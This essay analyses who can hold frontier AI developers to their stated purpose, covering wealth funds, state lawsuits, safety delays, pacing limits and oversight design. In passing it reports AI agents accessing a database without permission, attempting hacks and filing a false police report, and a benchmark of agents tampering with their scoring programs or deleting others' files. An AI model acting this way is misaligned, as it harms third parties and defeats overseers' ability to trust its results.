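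Apertus was already far from the frontier when it was released. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, and training it took roughly 6.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about three times as many for GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 75 times as many for Grok 4, released two months before Apertus. On general language tests, Apertus scored about the same as a Meta model of the same size that was more than a year old.

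Swiss voters have only indirect influence over Apertus. They elect a parliament, which elects the government, which appoints the board that oversees both universities. They can also force a referendum on a new AI law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, but that right does not cover a university's decision to release a model. Users of Apertus have a different protection, because nobody can take away a copy they have already downloaded. The same openness would be dangerous for a frontier model, because nobody could recall it if it had a serious flaw.

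### A share of the money

A public wealth fund would give citizens a stake in private frontier developers. Sam Altman proposed one in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would pay a tax in shares worth 2.5% of their market value, landowners would pay a similar tax in cash, and every adult citizen would receive money and shares. Newer proposals, including Altman's idea of a 5% stake and Bernie Sanders's bill for a 50% one, apply specifically to AI companies.

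The sums per person vary widely. At the offering price, a 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth $220 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would receive $11 a year. Sanders's office expects his fund to hold $7 trillion. At the same rate, it would pay each person about $1,030 a year.

The fund would also need cash to make these payments, and a fast-growing AI company spends its money on computers. Even if Anthropic paid out its entire adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion a quarter, that would come to only $21 a year for each American. To pay more, the fund would have to sell shares and lose the votes that came with them.

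Alaska has made such payments for longer than any other US state. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000 and the fund was worth more than $80 billion.

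Alaskans do not decide how the fund votes its shares. The governor appoints its six trustees, two of them from the cabinet. Owning the fund also gives residents no say over where oil companies drill. The state's elected government regulates drilling, and could do so without the fund.

Residents do not even control the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, which cut the payment to $1,022 a person. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the legislature had to approve the money each year and the governor could veto it, so residents had no automatic right to the full amount.

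Alaskans have defended the annual dividend they receive from the state's Permanent Fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government services. An AI dividend might create similar loyalty, and politicians who wanted to slow the industry would then have to justify a possible cut in voters' payments.

A fund could still give the public the power to sue directors over how they balance profit and public benefit, which individual citizens lack. With 5% of Anthropic, it would be far above Delaware's $2 million threshold for such suits, and it could easily afford the legal fees. Its managers would decide whether to sue, however, so citizens would need some way to question and replace them.

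### What state attorneys general can demand

Most Americans own no shares in an AI developer and depend on public officials to act for them. State attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, a separate role from their supervision of charities such as OpenAI's foundation. A coalition of 42 attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI in June 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, New York's attorney general served a subpoena for documents about advertising, health data, the treatment of children and older people, and the company's models and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

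A subpoena lets officials see documents that a company would not show its users or even most of its shareholders. The public may not see them unless a case goes to court. In mid-November, Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026) listed the states' cases against OpenAI and did not include a joint suit by the 42.

Some states have sued on their own, starting with Florida on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman personally as well as five OpenAI entities. The state accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance, and is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On 28 September, Florida also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without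 outside oversight.

OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by then, but Florida's motion was probably not the reason. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, reported on the day of the motion that OpenAI had recently announced the pause. The June lawsuit, the summer's hacking incidents and the company's own safety rules may all have contributed.

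Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Most of their allegations concern harm to children and bad medical advice, but the states also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

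Similar suits led Meta to agree in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, in a settlement with nearly every state, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But those states could point to teenagers they said the products had already harmed, and a court may find it harder to stop a model that has not hurt anyone yet.

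| Who is acting | Law | What they want | Latest reported stage, mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 state attorneys general | State powers of investigation | OpenAI's internal records | Investigation opened in June; no joint suit reported |
| Florida | Consumer protection, negligence and public nuisance, among others | Penalties, damages and outside oversight of new OpenAI models | Motion for a temporary order pending |
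| Eight other states | Consumer protection | Penalties, a safer ChatGPT and limits on self-improving models | Suits filed in October |
| Four nonprofits | California's Unfair Competition Law | An order halting frontier development at five companies | Suit filed on 12 November; no ruling |
| Four paying subscribers | Federal antitrust law | A ruling against an alleged joint slowdown | Suit filed in September |

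### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation is also a defendant. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that discovered xAI had given up its public benefit status.

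The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful. Two are trying to build AI that improves itself and trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers and systems that can escape their developers' control.

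Until 2004 anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses, and California's voters restricted it that year through a ballot measure, Proposition 64. A private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, the state's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation could meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. The nonprofits therefore say that they had to divert resources from other planned work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). An ordinary person could not sue merely because they are afraid of AI.

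The plaintiffs use the companies' own statements as evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Such remarks suggest that the executives foresaw serious danger, but they do not establish how likely it is. Anthropic's share registration was more carefully worded, warning that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law required Anthropic to disclose its risks to investors, and plaintiffs who own no shares then used the disclosure as evidence.

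The complaint also describes harm that has already happened or nearly happened. AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database without permission, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge could respond to these incidents with a narrower order, such as one that keeps agents off the open internet during tests. To ban all frontier development, the judge would have to accept a forecast about models that do not exist yet.

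The suit relies partly on public nuisance, and courts have disagreed about how far that doctrine reaches. Californian cities and counties used it successfully against lead paint makers in a case that began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to Johnson & Johnson's sale of opioids, partly because the court thought the legislature should make policy on such a broad problem. The AI companies will probably argue that legislatures should also decide whether to halt an entire technology.

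If the nonprofits did win, the order would apply to five competitors at once, so none could use the delay to overtake the others. But developers elsewhere could continue. A single judge, elected only by San Francisco's voters, would also have decided a matter that affects the whole world, at the request of unelected organisations.

### The delay test

Citizens would depend on someone inside the company to reveal that its safety team had asked for a two-quarter delay. A California law passed in 2025 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. An attorney general who received such a report could subpoena the team's findings. The $4 billion in lost revenue would be about $12 per American, so few citizens would have a strong financial reason to oppose the delay.

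A consultation would not help citizens much. People who helped draft a model's principles might have included one about caution, but the company would decide whether an unexplained behaviour was serious enough to invoke it. An appeals board like Meta's could not hear a complaint until somebody had used the model. A public wealth fund could sue the directors but, like any other shareholder, would probably lose.

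A court could order the delay even if the founder, the board and every investor objected. It would need to act before the launch, but in mid-November Florida's request for a temporary order had been pending for more than six weeks, long enough for a company to release a finished model. The risk of a later penalty might persuade the company to wait, since Meta's settlement with the states cost more than four times the $4 billion at stake. That threat is weaker if the likely harm is hard to trace to one model.

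The law could also make waiting harder if the company wanted its rivals to wait too. In September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but say that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had asked the government to mediate, or at least enable, talks between the developers. Without that help, a developer considering a six-month delay would risk an antitrust case if it agreed on the delay with its competitors, or losing customers to them if it delayed alone.

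## The cases compared: which arrangements resisted capture

A court can stop an AI developer only if somebody sues in time, while a founder with most of the votes can decide in an afternoon. The table compares the eight cases by five powers that can hold a company to its purpose: appointing directors, removing them, suing, seeing information and changing the rules. The last column shows the result of the delay test, in which a safety team asks for a six-month delay that would cost $4 billion in revenue.

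| Case | Who appoints and removes directors | Who can sue | Who sees inside | Who can change the rules | Who decides on the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX | The founders | Shareholders, over harm to the company or themselves | The board and executives | The founders, with the board | The founders |
| OpenAI | Its foundation | Two attorneys general | The foundation's safety committee and, at intervals, the attorneys general | The foundation, after notice to the attorneys general | The safety committee, unless the foundation's board overrides it |
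| Anthropic | The trust for four seats, the founders for three | Stockholders with at least $2 million in shares | The trust, with exceptions | The board and the founders; the founders and employees may be able to override the trust | The chief executive, unless a board majority overrules him |
| Ben & Jerry's, Hershey and Novo Nordisk | A self-electing board, a trust and a foundation | At Hershey, the attorney general; at Ben & Jerry's, hardly anyone | The owner's managers at Ben & Jerry's; the controlling body elsewhere | The owner at Ben & Jerry's; the controlling body elsewhere, within the law | The owner at Ben & Jerry's; the controlling body elsewhere |
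| Defence contracts | The company's usual electors | The supplier, to challenge its exclusion | The department, but only for its own uses | The department for its contracts, Congress for the law | The company, under threat of losing business |
| State-owned companies | The government | Other shareholders | The ministry and public auditors | The government and legislature | The board in Norway, the ruler in an autocracy |
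| International consortia | Member governments | Hardly anyone | Government delegates | The members, often unanimously | The members, with a result that depends on the voting rule |
| Citizens | Nobody on their behalf | Attorneys general, and people who have lost money or property | Attorneys general, by subpoena | Legislatures; for a consultation, the company | A court, if it acts before the launch |

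### Who captured each arrangement

Capture was unnecessary at Alphabet and Meta because their founders hold control under rules that investors accepted when they bought the shares, and neither company had a legal duty to a wider purpose. xAI had such a duty but gave it up under Elon Musk without telling the public.

Owners and investors gained most at Ben & Jerry's, where the owner emptied the board, and at OpenAI, which dropped its cap on profits. OpenAI's employees helped its investors by forcing the board to take Sam Altman back, shortly before the employees were due to sell shares. Anthropic's employees could have a similar influence if the founders asked them to help override the trust.

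Brazilian politicians used Petrobras to pay their parties. A Pennsylvania official also served a narrow interest, though lawfully, by putting a town's wishes ahead of the school that Hershey's trust was meant to fund. The Pentagon failed to make Anthropic drop its last two limits, though it obtained looser terms from other developers. The United States weakened Intelsat, the satellite consortium it had founded, by licensing competitors at home.

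Guardians can also put their own interests first. Nine of the eleven directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company board they supervise, and Anthropic's trustees can renew one another's terms without limit. In both cases, the people who would have to notice a problem might be part of it, though neither fact proves capture.

### What separated the arrangements that held

An outside enforcer made the clearest difference. OpenAI dropped its plan to end its nonprofit's control after two attorneys general intervened. Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped the sale of Hershey within weeks, and Brazilian police uncovered a scheme that Petrobras's official supervisors had missed or tolerated for years. The directors of Ben & Jerry's had no public official to support them, and a judge found that they could not sue in the company's name. But enforcers have their own constituents, which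 is why one of California's conditions is that OpenAI keep its offices in the state.

It also helped if the controlled party could not change the rules alone. CERN has given each state one vote since 1954, and any single member can block an amendment. Facebook abolished its referendums and the owner of Ben & Jerry's rewrote the conditions for sitting on the board, and neither needed the consent of the people those rules protected. But it may be possible to get around even a rule that nobody can change. Unilever transferred its Israeli ice cream business to the licensee, and the United States licensed Intelsat's rivals without changing any votes on Intelsat's board.

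Independent funding has kept overseers in existence more reliably than it has given them influence. Meta's Oversight Board has its own trust fund and survives, whereas the Ben & Jerry's Foundation lost its income. Yet Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board. A company's own need for money may matter more than how its overseer is funded. OpenAI gave up its profit cap while seeking capital, while Hershey and Novo Nordisk seldom faced the same pressure to raise money.

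Published information achieved little unless somebody could act on it. Facebook published the results of votes that went against it and adopted its new rules anyway. AI developers now disclose more than they did. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic chose these measures itself, but it also promised to give evaluators from several outside organisations the kind of access its own risk teams have. Nearly every version of the delay test is weak where executives can bury a safety team's request for a delay. Outside evaluators with this access could learn of the request, but they could not order the delay.

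These cases are too few to rank the safeguards precisely. They are also mostly famous ones, and a guardian that quietly gave way or succeeded would have left less of a record.

### Whether legal form predicts conduct

If guardians and public benefit charters work, companies that have them should behave differently from companies that do not. To test this, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, describes each company's legal structure, assesses its practices against its mission and then considers how anyone could enforce that mission. Because OpenAI changed its legal form, Lévesque can also compare the company before and after the change.

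All three companies claim to benefit humanity, but Lévesque finds that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". They do so because AI is so expensive to train and run that every developer depends on investors or a profitable parent. Anthropic, for instance, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

The word "any" is too strong. Anthropic risked several billion dollars in its dispute with the Pentagon, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026. Defenders of the finding could answer that a reputation for caution also attracts customers and staff, so these decisions may have served the companies' long-term financial interest. That answer makes the finding hard to disprove, since almost any act of restraint might eventually be profitable.

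According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. One of these companies has a trust, one has a foundation and two have controlling founders. That all four weakened their commitments despite these differences also points to common pressures.

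The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Reviewers graded nine developers in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic came first with a C+, and all nine got a D+ or worse for existential safety, meaning their preparation for the most extreme risks.

A second comparison is between the models themselves. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic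 had the seven lowest cheating rates. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) gives the figures for Claude and Grok.

| Company | Who chooses the board | Safety index, July 2026 | Cheating rate, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust and the founders | C+ (2.66) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | A foundation | C (2.28) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | Two founders | C (2.01) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
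| Meta | One founder | D+ (1.32) | – |
| xAI | One founder | F (0.65) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

At first sight, the results in the table look better for companies with mission guardians. Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two of the nine companies in the index that have them, took the top two places. In a random ordering, the chance of that would be 1 in 36.

Besides chance, the founders' concern about safety could explain Anthropic's higher grade. They had that concern before they designed the trust, and it could have produced both the trust and the grade. Separating the two explanations would require companies whose founders were equally concerned but chose different structures, and there are far too few developers for that. Companies also differ in age, wealth, products and the talent they can hire. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) notes that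 models with openly available weights did worst in Gray Swan's tests, so how a developer distributes a model may also be linked to the model's behaviour.

Differences are also larger between companies of the same type than between types. Founders control Google's parent, Meta and xAI, yet their scores range from 2.01 to 0.65. That 1.36-point gap is about twice the one between Anthropic and Google. Since the previous index, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh, according to the institute. Each company's founder stayed in charge throughout. In the cheating test, one Google model cheated almost eight times as often as another under the same board and shareholders.

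The measurements also have problems. The index includes a grade for governance and accountability, so any link it shows between good structures and good scores is partly circular. Averaging the other five letter grades leaves Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the same order but narrows Anthropic's lead over Google by about a quarter. Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, chairs the committee that can halt a release at OpenAI, the company that came first in Gray Swan's test. Gray Swan publishes its methods and a policy on independence, and nothing suggests that it favoured OpenAI, but the connection is a reason for another laboratory to repeat the test.

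### Amoral drift and what guardians can still do

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses the term "amoral drift" for the pull of profit on companies with a social purpose. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described the mechanism in 2017. In their takeover example, a company has 1,000 shareholders, each of whom would give up $150 to stop it from doing some harm. A bidder who does not mind the harm offers each of them $100 more than their shares are worth. Each shareholder knows that one sale will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so each accepts, and the harm goes ahead although they all opposed it.

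Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023 had an effect similar to a takeover bid. A single employee who cared about the mission could not have saved the board by refusing to sign the letter against it, and would probably have lost money if the company collapsed. The chapter treats the way Microsoft and the staff reinstated Altman as possible drift. That caution is justified, because many employees may have sincerely believed that Altman served the mission better than the directors who dismissed him.

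Guardians may still affect how far and how fast a company drifts. OpenAI's safety committee has twice formally asked for a delay. Guardians are most likely to succeed when executives are undecided and the cost is modest. At the delay test's rate of $4 billion for 26 weeks, a two-week delay costs about $300 million, so a committee can demand one without threatening the company's finances.

Anthropic has since announced a longer delay. On 30 November 2026, twelve days after the company priced its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,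 calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models.

The announcement counts against the view that a listed developer will never slow down voluntarily. It is weaker evidence for guardians, because Amodei presented the delay as the company's own decision and nothing public suggests that the trust asked for it. The six-week delay is also less than a quarter as long as the one in the test, and Anthropic postponed the start of training instead of holding back a finished product with customers waiting. At the test's rate, the delay would cost roughly $920 million. Because the founders had voting control, investors who disliked the decision could do little except sell.

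### Why one company can only slow down so much

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimated that in most cases they lead Chinese developers by no more than 6 to 12 months. A company that waited six months while its rivals continued might therefore lose its lead and some of its influence over how others behave.

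The loss depends heavily on what rivals do. Suppose two developers each have a model that would bring in $4 billion in revenue over six months. If both wait, most customers wait too, and each company might permanently lose $1 billion. If only one waits, it might lose the full $4 billion, some of it to the other. Both companies might think the extra safety is worth $1 billion but not $4 billion, particularly since a company that waited alone would still leave the public exposed to the risks of its rival's model. Each then releases its model, although both would have preferred a joint delay.

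Competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then became more interested in the same practices. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that while Anthropic has more influence when it leads, leading also speeds up the whole field. The method suits practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a risk report, but a rival is unlikely to give up $4 billion because of it.

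In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed limits that several developers could adopt. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing them on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so a lower number means a better model. Each company would promise not to go below a given perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

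Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors. He wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then supported the plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that common rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and said OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

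Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own figures in return and offering to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, objected that perplexity measures a model only after its first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code, which can make it much more capable without improving its perplexity score. A company could stay within the limit and move its effort into the second stage. Kaplan values perplexity as a research tool, but this is one of three drawbacks he sees in basing a limit on it.

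These objections concern the measure, and both companies accept the principle of pacing. The lack of enforcement is a larger problem. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that the proposal names no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty. In Mark Bovens's terms it has no forum, so a company that broke its promise would face only criticism. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would also have to take part, or the companies that agreed would fall behind them. American developers who enforced a joint slowdown could face an antitrust suit like the one four subscribers have already filed.

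### Safety committees, regulators and divided oversight

Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. American law already requires listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, so the idea has a precedent. A legal requirement would also bind competitors equally, so investors could not punish one start-up for accepting it.

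The proposal would need a wider scope to reach Alphabet and Meta, which are not start-ups. Having a committee also guarantees little. Alphabet's new risk committee met only once in 2025, and Meta's committee members would be directors whom Mark Zuckerberg can replace. The law would change the result of the delay test only if it gave the committee power to stop a release, staff who answer to it, and members whom a controlling shareholder cannot dismiss during a dispute.

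Strine relies more on rules from outside the company. He compares business to a football match in which even the cleanest players foul to survive when the referee is lax. At first, he would make companies strictly liable for harm their AI causes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. A company could not excuse itself by saying it did not understand its own system. If the responsible subsidiary could not pay, liability would move up the chain of owners until it reached one that could. Later, companies might earn a defence by showing with reliable evidence that their systems were safer than human decision-making.

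Strict liability would make developers pay for harms they can now leave to others, but no company can pay more than it is worth. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and a six-month delay costing $4 billion would remove that risk. The delay is worthwhile because it prevents an expected $10 billion of harm. But a developer worth $1.5 trillion can lose at most that amount, so its expected liability is only $1.5 billion, and it would save money by releasing the model without the delay.

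For harm on that scale, a regulator has to act before the release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The strictest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a licence for each advanced model. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

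The government has already delayed a release without having such a law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the government's request, so that officials could assess it. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) add in *AISN #77* that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. The government can make such requests of companies of every legal form, which no trust or foundation can do, but whether it makes them depends on who is in office. A licensing agency would belong to the same executive branch that, according to one federal judge, punished Anthropic for public criticism, so it would need to publish reasons for its decisions and companies would need a quick way to appeal to a court. Strine adds that dangerous AI is a threat wherever its developer is based, and wants the rich democracies to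 regulate together.

Dividing oversight among bodies with different interests would make it harder for one group to capture them all. Anthropic's trust and founders can each block a sale of the company, and OpenAI's foundation must notify two attorneys general before it gives up its main rights. If three overseers could each stop a release, and each independently had a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model, at least one would stop it about 97% of the time. But if each also had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, they would hold up about 27% of the safe ones.

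The gain disappears if the overseers are not independent. Three bodies that rely on the same company report will tend to miss the same danger, and the chance of catching it could fall back towards 70%. Sharing nine directors, as OpenAI's foundation and company do, has much the same effect. Divided oversight therefore needs separate members, separate sources of information, and a rule about who may lift an objection.
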